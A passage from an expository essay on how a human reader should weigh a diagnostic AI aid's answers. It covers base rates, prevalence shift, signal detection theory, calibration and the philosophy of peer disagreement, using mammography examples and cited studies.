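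Doctors make a further selection when they decide whom to investigate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a screening trial with 54,991 women. After a panel discussion, doctors recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the software had flagged, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. The 22% covers only the recalled women, but among all the women whom only the software had flagged, doctors found cancer in about 1% (4.6% × 22%). The true share could be higher, because the panel may have dismissed some real cancers. The corresponding figure for women whom only one radiologist had flagged is 0.5%.

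### When the population changes

The base rate can change when an aid moves to a new hospital or when a disease becomes more common in winter. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested what happens when developers ignore such changes. They trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and evaluated them on balanced data, then on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without adjustment, accuracy on the new data differed from the original figure by as much as 18 percentage points. They recommend estimating the base rate in the new setting, for example from medical records or epidemiological research, and then adjusting the classifier's scores to it. The adjustment reduced the average penalty for errors by about a quarter, and it still worked when the estimated base rates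 were slightly off.

Godau and colleagues make an assumption that the two formulas also need if old accuracy figures are to carry over. The disease must cause the appearance of the image, and that appearance must not change among people with the disease or among people without it. Only the mix of the two groups may change, so sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when the base rate changes.

Comparisons across many studies suggest that a test's sensitivity and specificity are only roughly stable, though *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that studies with a higher base rate tended to report higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, also found lower specificity, but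 no consistent pattern for sensitivity. This is probably because patients in a referral clinic differ from people at a screening. Referral patients with the disease may have a more advanced form that is easier to see, and those without it often have another problem that resembles it. Leeflang and colleagues advise clinicians to take accuracy figures from studies with a base rate close to their own.

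For a rare condition, this correction is usually small compared with the effect of the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, if the aid's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.90, its lone "yes" would still be wrong 96% of the time.

Equipment and patients can also change together. Kelly and colleagues chose a threshold for Google's mammography software using data from 2016, then ran the software silently at two London screening services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, up from 6.5% in the 2016 data, and the researchers had to make it less sensitive after about two weeks. Updating only the base rate would not be enough if an aid raised twice as many false alarms and found no more cancers, because that would double the odds that the aid is wrong when it alone flags a case.

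### Over-reliance as neglect of the base rate

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who rely too heavily on an aid may be showing *base-rate neglect*. Psychologists have long documented this tendency to judge a case by the evidence at hand and give too little weight to how common the condition is. On this account, a user treats the aid's reliability as the probability that its answer is right.

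Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways of making the mistake. A person may treat "present" and "absent" as equally likely, whatever the true base rate, or may confuse the share of tumours that the aid flags with the share of flagged patients who have a tumour. At a base rate of 1%, a patient flagged by the aid in the table has an 8.3% chance of having a tumour, before accounting for the human's answer, but a person who makes the mistake in either way would estimate 90%.

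Suppose a person answers "no" and the aid flags the case. If the person assumes a base rate of 50%, they will put the chance that the flag is wrong at 35%, when it is really 98%, and will give up a "no" that was almost certainly correct.

But Mikhaylova and colleagues work through only the case where the aid says "yes" and the human says "no". When the answers are reversed, a person who neglects the base rate thinks the aid has a 64% chance of being wrong, but the true chance is 2%. The person then overrules an aid that is nearly always right in such cases, which is *under*-reliance. Someone who assumes a base rate of 50% sides with the "yes" in all 2,824 disagreements in the table and is wrong in 2,772 of them. Of those errors, 1,881 come from accepting the aid's answer and 891 from rejecting it.

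So with these accuracies, base-rate neglect makes people favor the answer "yes", not the machine. The proposal can be tested by checking whether people accept the aid's lone "no" as readily as its lone "yes". If they do, simple deference is a better explanation than base-rate neglect. The aid can have a related problem if it was trained on too many cases of a rare disease. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an experiment with 46 people, this bias and the users' base-rate neglect reinforced each other.

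Mikhaylova and colleagues designed a prototype interface to reduce over-reliance. The user first records a prediction and its probability, then sees the aid's answer and the aid's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The interface treats the user's probability as the prior and calculates the posterior. A slider lets the user see how a different prior would change the result.

This matches the calculation above only if the user has already accounted for the base rate in the number they enter. A user who starts from 1% and finds nothing on the scan should enter about 0.2%, which the aid's flag raises to 1.9%, as in the table. A user who starts from 50% will instead enter about 17%, and the interface will return 65%. The interface combines the two opinions correctly, but the result is still wrong because the user started from the wrong base rate. Showing the local base rate before the user enters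 a number would address that error more directly.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from a forensic decision experiment. They concluded that the neglect may vary from case to case rather than be a stable habit of particular people. They also argued that making an aid more accurate could by itself worsen over-reliance.

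The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose the aid's sensitivity and specificity both rise to 0.99 while the base rate stays at 1%. When only the aid answers "yes", it is now wrong 83% of the time, but a human who assumes a base rate of 50% would estimate 5%. The gap between the estimate and the true figure has grown from 64 to 78 percentage points. However, the number of cases in which only the aid answers "yes" and is wrong has fallen from 1,881 to 188 in 20,000, so even a person who accepts the aid's answer every time makes far fewer mistakes than before.

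## Taking account of how strong each side's evidence is

So far, a "no" from a radiologist who hesitated has counted the same as a "no" from one who recognised a harmless cyst at a glance. The human in the running example is right 80% of the time, so every answer they give gets a likelihood ratio of 4. If the person or the aid also reports how sure they are, the calculation can use the strength of the evidence in each case.

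### Adding up the evidence

Let *L*<sub>A</sub> and *L*<sub>H</sub> be the likelihood ratios of the aid's and the human's evidence, now for the hypothesis that the condition is present. Under conditional independence, both multiply the prior odds, so their logarithms add:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{both})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{both})}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\log L_A+\log L_H$$

Evidence for the condition adds to the total, and evidence against it subtracts. The weighted vote described earlier is the special case in which a voter's evidence always has the same strength.

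Suppose the base rate is 50% and an aid with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 flags a scan. The prior log odds are zero, and the flag adds log 9, or 2.20. If the human's evidence is 2 to 1 against a tumour, the odds of a tumour are 9 to 2 and the chance that the aid is wrong is 18%. If the human's evidence is 5 to 1 against, the chance is 36%, and at 27 to 1 it is 75%. The earlier figure of 31% is the average over all disagreements, including those where the human's evidence is weak and those where it is strong.

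In practice people and aids report probabilities, not likelihood ratios. When the base rate is 50%, the likelihood ratio equals the reported odds, so a reported probability of 80% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend multiplying the reported odds as a shortcut for full Bayesian updating, and they contrast this with the more familiar shortcut of averaging the probabilities. If the aid puts the chance of a tumour at 90% and the human puts it at 20%, the average is 55%, but multiplying the odds of 9 and 1/4 gives 9 to 4, or 69%.

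The two rules differ more sharply when both parties lean the same way. An average can never exceed the higher report, but multiplying the odds from two independent reports of 80% gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and argue that it is often reasonable. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that it occurs because multiplying the odds in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own.

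At any other base rate, both reports already contain the prior, and multiplying them counts it twice. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If each friend says 80% for Saturday and knows nothing beyond the climate, multiplying gives odds of 64 to 1, though nobody has learned anything. The remedy is to divide out the shared prior once for every report after the first. For a person and an aid, this gives

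$$\text{posterior odds}=\frac{\text{aid's odds}\times\text{human's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The correction is large when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of patients have a tumour, and the aid and the human each put this patient's chance at 10%, so both would answer "no". Multiplying their odds of 1/9 each gives a chance of about 1%. But moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence of 11 to 1 in favour of a tumour. Each party has found evidence that strong, and together their evidence raises the chance to 55%.

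The user should divide out the prior built into the report, which may differ from the local base rate. If developers tuned an aid on images of which half showed tumours, the built-in prior odds are 1 to 1. Its "90%" then means evidence of 9 to 1, and the user should multiply the local prior odds by 9.

### Two bell curves and a cutoff

To work out how often a human will have strong evidence, we need a model of how evidence varies from case to case. The standard model is *signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone trying to tell whether a person is approaching down a foggy street. Footsteps, a whiff of perfume and a vague outline combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. That number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies from one occasion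 to the next because both the fog and the observer's neural responses vary.

For a radiologist, the number represents how much a scan looks like cancer. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the numbers for healthy patients form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that the numbers for patients with tumours form an overlapping curve of the same width, centred on a higher number. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the observer can tell the groups apart. The observer answers "yes" whenever the number is above some cutoff.

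Put zero halfway between the curves, so that their centres are at −*d*′/2 and +*d*′/2. With the cutoff at zero, the observer is equally accurate on both groups. Eighty per cent of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre, so a human who is right 80% of the time on both groups has a *d*′ of twice 0.84, or 1.68. By the same reasoning, the aid's 90% corresponds to a *d*′ of 2.56. When the two accuracies differ, the general formula is

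$$d'=z(\text{sensitivity})-z(1-\text{specificity})$$

where *z* converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations.

Moving the cutoff changes the balance between missed tumours and false alarms but doesn't change *d*′. The more cautious human from the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, has a *d*′ of 2.49 and a cutoff 0.40 to the right of the midpoint. The same person would be right about 89% of the time on both groups if the cutoff were at the midpoint. This human discriminates nearly as well as the aid, even though a sensitivity of 0.80 looks much worse than the aid's 0.90.

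The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence *x* is the height of the tumour curve at that point divided by the height of the healthy curve. Most of the formula for the bell curve cancels, leaving

$$L_H=\frac{e^{-(x-d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x+d'/2)^2/2}}=e^{d'x}$$

so log *L*<sub>H</sub> is simply *d*′*x*. For the human with a *d*′ of 1.68, evidence at zero favours neither answer. Evidence at −1 is 5.4 to 1 against a tumour, and evidence at −2 is 29 to 1 against.

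Landy shows that "yes" is the more probable answer when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − π)/π, the odds that the condition is absent. The best cutoff for someone working alone is therefore the logarithm of those odds, divided by *d*′. This cutoff is zero at a base rate of 50% and rises as the condition becomes rarer, because a "yes" then requires stronger evidence.

### How the aid's answer moves the cutoff

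Robinson and Sorkin's contingent-criterion model, from 1985, treats the aid's answer as a change in the prior. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call it the most common account of how people use aids that answer only "yes" or "no". After a "yes" from the aid, the condition is more probable than before, so the human should accept weaker evidence for it. After a "no", the human should demand stronger evidence. There are thus two cutoffs:

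$$c_{\text{yes}}=\frac{1}{d'_H}\log\frac{(1-\pi)(1-sp_A)}{\pi\,se_A}\qquad c_{\text{no}}=\frac{1}{d'_H}\log\frac{(1-\pi)\,sp_A}{\pi(1-se_A)}$$

In each formula, the fraction is the odds that the condition is absent, given the aid's answer. The order in which the evidence arrives doesn't change the result, so a person can record a provisional reading before seeing the aid's answer and then apply the rule.

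In the running example with a base rate of 50%, the fractions are 1/9 and 9, and the cutoffs are −1.31 and +1.31. If the aid flags the scan, the human should answer "no" only if their own evidence against a tumour is stronger than 9 to 1. A human whose evidence is 5 to 1 against would rightly say "no" when working alone, but should now say "yes". The human should agree with the aid unless they have strong evidence against its answer, even if they have no evidence for it.

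How often will this human have evidence that strong? Suppose the aid has flagged a healthy patient. The human's evidence then comes from the curve centred at −0.84, and 32% of that curve lies below −1.31. If the patient does have a tumour, the evidence comes from the curve centred at +0.84, and only 1.6% of it lies that far to the left. The percentages are the same when the aid has answered "no". Out of 1,000 cases, the results are:

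| Human's own evidence | Aid wrong | Aid right | Total | Chance the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against the aid, stronger than 9 to 1** | 32 | 14 | 46 | 69% |
| **Against the aid, but weaker** | 48 | 166 | 214 | 22% |
| **On the aid's side** | 20 | 720 | 740 | 3% |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the same 260 disagreements as before, the aid is wrong 31% of the time. Grading the evidence splits them into a small group where the aid is probably wrong and a large group where it is probably right. If the human overrides the aid only in the first group, the pair corrects 32 mistakes and introduces 14, which raises accuracy from 90% to about 91.8%. The aid is wrong in well over half of these overrides, which meets Campagner and colleagues' condition for beating it.

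*d*′ also gives the pair's accuracy directly. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to the study *Leaving money on the table* (2025), writes the pair's sensitivity as

$$se_{\text{pair}}=se_A\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'_H}{2}-c_{\text{yes}}\right)+(1-se_A)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'_H}{2}-c_{\text{no}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. In the example this is 0.90 × 0.984 + 0.10 × 0.321, or 0.918. Replacing *se*<sub>A</sub> with the aid's false-alarm rate and *d*′<sub>H</sub>/2 with −*d*′<sub>H</sub>/2 gives the pair's false-alarm rate, here 0.082.

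The gain is small because a human with 80% accuracy seldom has evidence as strong as 9 to 1, and so leaves 68 of the aid's 100 mistakes uncorrected. A human as accurate as the aid would have such evidence much more often, and the pair would reach 95.2% accuracy. That pair could not exceed 90% if the base rate were 50% and each gave only an answer, without saying how strong the evidence for it was.

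*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) found the same pattern by calculating the best possible *d*′ for many pairs, with the aid's cutoff chosen to suit the human. A human and an aid that each have a *d*′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, which raises accuracy from 69% to 74% at even base rates. An aid with a *d*′ of 2 improves only to 2.06 when paired with a human whose *d*′ is 1.

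### Moving the cutoff too little or too far

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when the human's two cutoffs are too close together or too far apart. If the human in the running example moves them half as far as the formulas require, evidence of 3 to 1 is enough for an override. The human then catches 57 of the aid's 100 mistakes but also overturns 61 of its 900 correct answers. Accuracy falls to just under 90%, slightly worse than the aid would do alone. If the human moves the cutoffs twice as far as required, an override takes evidence of 81 to 1. Most of the human's knowledge then goes unused, but accuracy is still 90.4%.

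When the aid is much weaker than the human, the greater danger is instead moving the cutoffs too far, which can make the pair less accurate than the human alone. Moving them too little only misses a small gain. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally moved their cutoffs too little for good aids and too far for worthless ones.

The bar of 9 to 1 applies only at a base rate of 50%. At 1%, the odds of a tumour are 1 to 99, and a flag from the same aid raises them to only 1 to 11. The human should then contradict the flag and answer "no" unless their own evidence for a tumour is stronger than 11 to 1. After a "no" from the aid, they would need evidence of 891 to 1 to answer "yes". At either base rate, answering "yes" takes 81 times stronger evidence after a "no" than after a flag, because this ratio depends only on the aid's sensitivity and specificity.

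The model assumes that an alert does not shift the human's two bell curves. That may not hold if the alert appears before the human has looked. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment suggesting that people discriminate differently depending on whether there is an alert, perhaps because they examine flagged cases more carefully. The formulas would then need one *d*′ for cases with an alert and another for cases without. They also need a correction when the human's evidence overlaps with the aid's. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) is part of the early work on such overlap.

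### When the aid also reports how sure it is

An aid that is right in 90% of cases is nearly certain about some of them and close to guessing on others. If it reports a calibrated probability for each case, the human can adjust the bar every time. At even base rates, an aid that gives its answer a probability *q* sets the bar for an override at *q*/(1 − *q*). For the human with 80% accuracy, the results are:

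| Aid's probability for its own answer | Evidence needed to override | Reached when the aid is wrong | Reached when the aid is right | Chance the aid is wrong in an override | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 73% | 14% | 78% | 80.7% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 57% | 7% | 74% | 84.3% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 32% | 1.6% | 69% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 3% | 0.02% | 63% | 99.0% |

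When the aid is only 60% sure, a human who leans moderately the other way should overrule it, and involving the human raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. When the aid is 99% sure, involving the human adds about a hundredth of a percentage point. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that, if the human combines evidence correctly, the aid should decide alone when it is very confident, because the human's time costs more than the added accuracy is worth, and that the other cases should go to a human who can see the aid's prediction.

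To find the overall effect, suppose the aid's evidence also follows two bell curves, with a *d*′ of 2.56. Adding the two log likelihood ratios then gives a combined *d*′ of

$$\sqrt{d_A'^2+d_H'^2}=\sqrt{2.56^2+1.68^2}\approx 3.07$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 93.7%. The human's graded evidence improves on the aid by 1.8 percentage points when the aid gives only a bare answer, and by 3.7 when it gives a probability. The weights don't have to be exact to get most of this. Bartlett and McCarley describe a model in which the human simply gives the two readings equal weight, each measured in standard deviations, and here it would reach 93.3%.

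At a base rate of 50%, if two calibrated, independent parties disagree, the more confident one is more likely to be right, because the sum of their log odds takes the sign of whichever is larger in magnitude. If an aid is 70% sure of "yes" and a person is 80% sure of "no", then "no" is more likely to be correct, even if the aid has the better overall record.

### When stated confidence is wrong

All of this depends on the stated probabilities being well calibrated. Suppose an overconfident human doubles the logarithm of the odds, reporting 90% when the evidence supports only 75%. When this person follows the rule and overrides an aid with 90% accuracy, the real evidence may be as weak as 3 to 1. This has the same effect as moving the cutoffs only half as far as required. The aid is right in slightly more than half of the overrides, so the pair is less accurate than the aid alone.

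An underconfident aid causes the same harm. If it reports 75% for answers that are right 90% of the time, the human will override it when their own evidence against the answer is only a little stronger than 3 to 1, although it should have to exceed 9 to 1. If the aid is overconfident and reports 99% for those answers, the human will almost never have strong enough evidence to override it. The human then corrects about 3 of every 100 mistakes the aid makes instead of 32, and accuracy stays close to 90%.

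If the distortion is regular, raising the stated odds to a power can undo it. For the overconfident human the right power is one half, which turns 9 to 1 back into 3 to 1. Easwaran and colleagues discuss using such exponents as weights, to give some people's opinions more influence than others'. They point out that, oddly, a weight above 1 implies that the person undervalues their own evidence. For example, with a weight of 2 and an even prior, a report of 80% counts as 94%.

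A person can also give evidence the wrong weight when combining it. Agarwal and colleagues model this by multiplying the logarithm of the AI system's likelihood ratio by one weight and the logarithm of the human's own odds by another. A Bayesian uses 1 for both. They call a weight above 1 on the AI system's evidence *automation bias* and a weight below 1 *automation neglect*. This definition of automation bias is based on how a person weighs evidence, so unlike the Goddard count, it doesn't treat following a good aid that happens to be wrong as bias.

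If the two multipliers are equal, the human still weighs the two sides' evidence in the right proportion. At even base rates, they pick the right answer to act on but report too much or too little confidence in it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if automation neglect is the human's only mistake, seeing the AI system's prediction still improves their decisions. In the running example, a human who moves the cutoffs only half as far as required scores just below the aid's 90% but far above their own 80%. The prediction can make the human's decisions worse only if they make a further error, such as treating evidence they share with the AI system as separate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment both underweighted the AI system's predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

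## Whether to treat one's own judgement as one more instrument

The calculations so far treat the human's answer like a gauge reading with a known error rate. Grading the evidence makes the readings finer, but each reading's weight still depends on how often such readings are right. Unlike an outside observer, the person in a real disagreement has seen the reasons for their own answer. Can they count those reasons again, on top of the answer the reasons led to?

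Philosophers discuss this question under the name *peer disagreement*. Their examples involve two human judges, such as friends splitting a restaurant bill, but most of the arguments apply to any second source whose reliability one can estimate.

### Equal weight

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with two friends watching a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. Elga counts a friend as your *epistemic peer* about a claim if you think that, should the two of you disagree about it, each of you is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. Philosophers more often define peers as people who are equally intelligent, careful and familiar with the evidence. Under Elga's definition, the posterior probability that you are the mistaken one after disagreeing with a peer is 50%.

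On Elga's *equal weight view*, once you learn that a friend disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. You estimate that probability without using your own reasoning about the disputed question or what you know of your friend's.

The circumstances can include how much coffee each of you has drunk and how confident each of you was before comparing answers. If you think your friend would be wrong in 80% of disagreements in hot weather, then 80% is the right probability that your friend is wrong when you disagree on a hot day. But the circumstances can't include the reasoning that led to your answer, because assessing it would mean thinking through the dispute again.

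Despite its name, Elga's equal weight view also covers advisors who are better or worse than you. In the running example, the human knows before seeing any case that the aid will be wrong in 31% of their disagreements. On Elga's view, the human should still put the probability that the aid is wrong at 31% after studying the case and finding their own reasons persuasive, unless the circumstances are unusual.

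### Scoring the other party by one's own answers

Elga argues mainly from a long series of races whose results the friends never learn. If you were 70% confident in your own answer every time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30. You would become very confident that you were the better judge without having checked any results, and your friend could use the same races to reach the opposite conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*. It resembles testing your colour vision by looking at painted walls and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be.

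The running example shows how far this can distort an estimate. Over 1,000 cases, a human who always sides with themselves counts all 260 disagreements as errors by the aid, when only 80 were. They therefore rate the aid at 74% accuracy when it is 90% accurate. By the same count, their own accuracy is 100%, when it is 80%.

The 74% is how often the two agree. Even a perfect aid would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the human on all 200 questions the human got wrong.

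The error grows if the human then puts the 74% into the formula from the earlier section. Even with the correct figure of 80% for their own accuracy, they would calculate a 58% chance that the aid is wrong in the next disagreement, which would seem to justify the habit that produced the false 74%.

A milder bias has a similar effect. A human who is 70% confident in their own answer in every disagreement would expect the aid to be wrong in 182 of the 260, and would rate the aid's accuracy at 82% and their own at 92%. A human who uses the correct 31% would expect 80 aid errors, the number already implied by the two known accuracies. Their estimate of the aid's accuracy would not change, and it shouldn't, because nobody has checked any answers.

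### The case for extra weight

On the *extra weight view*, your own judgement deserves more weight than a peer's because it is yours. Richard Foley argues for something like this, and Christensen (2007) discusses his argument in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Nobody can form beliefs without trusting their own faculties. Other people's faculties are similar, so you have some reason to trust their opinions too. But that reason depends on your trust in yourself, and Foley thinks you lose that reason when someone contradicts you, because from your perspective they have become unreliable.

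The view also avoids a consequence that many people find hard to accept. If you have 99 peers, the equal weight view gives your own careful thinking only a hundredth of the total weight. Elga accepts this. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all independently get one answer and you get another, you should believe theirs.

In Christensen's best-known example, giving extra weight to your own judgement seems clearly wrong. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen concludes that each friend should think the two answers about equally likely. Trusting your own faculties doesn't justify favouring your own answer, because you also rely on them to remember how often you were wrong.

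In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view but agrees that bootstrapping is a serious problem for the extra weight view. Foley makes an exception when you have special reasons to think the other person is better placed to judge. A tested record of higher accuracy seems to be such a reason, so even Foley's argument gives the human in the running example little support for overruling the aid.

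The equal weight view has its own difficulty, because it needs an estimate of the other party's reliability that doesn't depend on the dispute. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions concerning souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, because she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions. Elga uses the example to explain why the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up all their political opinions.

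Kelly finds this hard to reconcile with the ban on bootstrapping, since Ann is grading Beth by Ann's own answers. If Ann had first learned about the many moral questions they agree on, she might have accepted Beth as a peer, and the ban would have stopped her from demoting Beth later. It seems wrong that the order in which she hears Beth's opinions should matter so much. I think this is a good objection to Elga's treatment of politics, but it doesn't apply to sources whose accuracy someone has measured against known outcomes.

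### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly defends a *total evidence view*. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a 20% probability for some hypothesis, but one says 20% and the other says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and Kelly objects that the evidence itself no longer plays any role. In a second example, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference takes them to 80%, and it seems odd that 80% should become reasonable just because two people made similar mistakes.

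On Kelly's view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and how each of you reacted to it. In the first example, the person who said 20% should become less sure, but shouldn't move all the way to 50%.

Kelly thinks disagreement counts for something, even against people who are right. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if one colleague after another examines it and calls it unsound. Kelly also accepts that splitting the difference is sometimes correct. Suppose two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone reads them out, and they get 5,863 and 5,883. If neither remembers the individual numbers, the two totals are all the evidence they have, and they are in the same position as people comparing two thermometers whose workings they can't see. Kelly argues that people who have compared their reasons have more evidence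 than their two answers, as if they could see how each thermometer worked.

This is also the basis of Kelly's answer to the bootstrapping argument. On the total evidence view, how confident you should be in yourself depends on who has read the evidence better in each case, so it isn't a fixed 70%. A student who takes a classmate for a peer might reasonably change their mind after hearing the classmate defend one view after another with flimsy arguments. Kelly admits that a dogmatic student could have the same impression of a classmate whose arguments were good, but thinks the difference between the two students matters even if neither can easily tell which one they are.

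Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle called *Independence*. Under this principle, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion when you decide how much someone else's opinion should count against it. Otherwise a non-expert could dismiss a whole field of experts on the grounds that they had all reached the wrong answer.

Christensen denies that this discards the original evidence. The person who misread it and said 80% is still at fault after moving to 50%, because responding properly to a disagreement doesn't undo an earlier mistake. The same is true of the two peers who ended up at 80%.

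Christensen also points out that your own answer can't serve as a check on itself. If you calculate $43, a friend independently getting $43 gives you a new reason to believe it, but noticing that you got $43 yourself does not.

In the running example, a human who treats their reasons as further evidence, as strong as their answer, would put the chance that the aid is wrong at 64% instead of 31%. The 64% figure was calculated earlier for two independent humans who agree, but here there is only one.

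Kelly could reply that the human did read the evidence correctly in 80 of the 260 disagreements and deserves to be more confident in those. But in the other 180 the human misread it, and their reasons may have seemed just as good. If the human can notice anything that separates the two groups, they can include it in the calculation, either as a circumstance or as stronger evidence. If not, a human who stands firm whenever their reasons seem good will do so in both groups and be wrong 69% of the time. Kelly may still be right about which beliefs are reasonable, but that doesn't help the human decide which answer to choose.

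### Two thermometers

You treat another person as a thermometer when you use their beliefs as a more or less reliable sign of the facts. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether you should treat yourself the same way, as a third party would. If so, it seems you can't trust your own convictions over someone else's unless you already had reason to think you were more likely to be right. White uses probability theory to suggest that this may not be as bad as it sounds.

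Roush's *Second Guessing* gives a rule for treating yourself as an instrument. Your confidence should match how reliable you believe you are when you are that confident. Suppose an eyewitness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns of research showing that confident witnesses are often mistaken. If the witness concludes that people who are this sure are right only 70% of the time, the witness's confidence should drop to 70%. The rule can also raise your confidence if you learn that you tend to be too cautious.

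Roush argues that treating both parties as thermometers doesn't imply giving them equal weight. The weighted vote described earlier is a simple illustration.

If you treat yourself as an instrument, you can even stand firm against someone who disagrees with you about everything. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs and credits White with discussing a similar idea more formally. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of claims, and the other 1% are right about only 1%. You have excellent reason to think yours is a good one, but a stranger's could be either kind. If the two contradict each other on a single yes/no claim, the chance that yours is right falls to about 60%. Christensen then imagines 17 contradictions in a row. If the almanacs' mistakes are independent, three are enough to make it more than 99% likely that the stranger has a bad almanac. You can then go back to trusting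 yours, even on the first claim.

You never had to assume that your almanac was right about any of the disputed claims, so this isn't bootstrapping. But you did have to start more certain of your almanac than of the stranger's. Otherwise, the contradictions would show only that one of the two was bad. The same is true of the human and the aid, who should disagree in 26% of cases. If they disagree in 50%, at least one of them is probably less accurate than expected, but the rate would be 50% if either one's accuracy had dropped to 50%.

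### Checked answers and absurd answers

People are sometimes right to stay confident when a peer disagrees. Christensen changes the restaurant example so that you work out the bill on paper, check it, and repeat it several times on a calculator, always getting $43. Your friend appears to do the same and announces $45. Most people think you should stay fairly confident in $43. This seems to support counting your own reasoning twice.

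Christensen explains why careful checking can favour your own answer over a friend's, without assuming that you are better at arithmetic. When you both do sums in your heads, the likely explanation for a disagreement is an ordinary slip, which you can't rule out for yourself any better than for your friend. After you have both checked extensively, a slip is extremely unlikely for either of you. The remaining explanations are strange ones, such as that one of you is joking or only pretending to check, and you can rule out most of these for yourself but not for your friend.

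Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that your friend is joking, and you know that you aren't. If each of you makes a slip in 1 of 20 mental sums, the odds that your answer is right are only about 51 to 50. If careful checking cuts slips to 1 in 100,000, the odds rise to about 100 to 1. You could have worked out both figures before seeing the bill, so neither depends on your getting $43.

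Sometimes the other person's answer is the reason to doubt it. In Kelly's version of the restaurant example, you calculate a share of $43 and your friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody thinks you should give the two answers equal weight, however good your friend's record is. Kelly argues that the bill's total is such strong evidence against $450 that your friend's opinion hardly matters. Elga treats the absurdity as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if you disagreed and your friend's answer struck you as insane, you would probably be right.

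Both explanations fit Bayes' rule, in which the absurdity counts as further evidence. Suppose that, among the disagreements in the running example, answers this absurd are 200 times more likely when the aid is wrong than when it is right. Then the odds that the aid is wrong rise from 4/9 to 800/9, and the probability rises from 0.31 to about 0.99.

For example, when the human and the aid disagree, 1 in 10 of the aid's wrong answers might be absurd, compared with 1 in 2,000 of its right ones. In a million cases, the aid would be wrong in 80,000 disagreements and right in 180,000. The human would find 8,000 absurd answers among the wrong ones and 90 among the right ones.

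Merely finding the aid's answer unconvincing is different, because people do so in nearly every disagreement, having just reached the opposite conclusion. The reaction is about as common in the 180 cases where the aid is right as in the 80 where it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability that the aid is wrong stays at about 31%. The human's answer becomes more likely to be right than the aid's only if a reaction is more than 2.25 times as common when the aid is wrong as when it is right.

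You can also reject the $450 answer without relying on your own calculation, because one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. If an answer seems absurd only because it is far from yours, that feeling may add little to the evidence you have already counted.

A strong feeling that the other answer is absurd is not enough by itself either. Elga imagines that your friend finds your answer just as insane as you find theirs. If this has happened many times, and each of you has had to admit being wrong in about half of the cases, you should think that you are equally likely to be right, no matter how ridiculous your friend's answer seems.

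## What shared errors do to the evidence in a disagreement

When a radiologist and an aid read the same image, both may miss a tumour hidden behind dense tissue. They then agree, so nobody has a reason to look again. Most of the calculations so far assume that such shared errors happen no more often than they would by chance.

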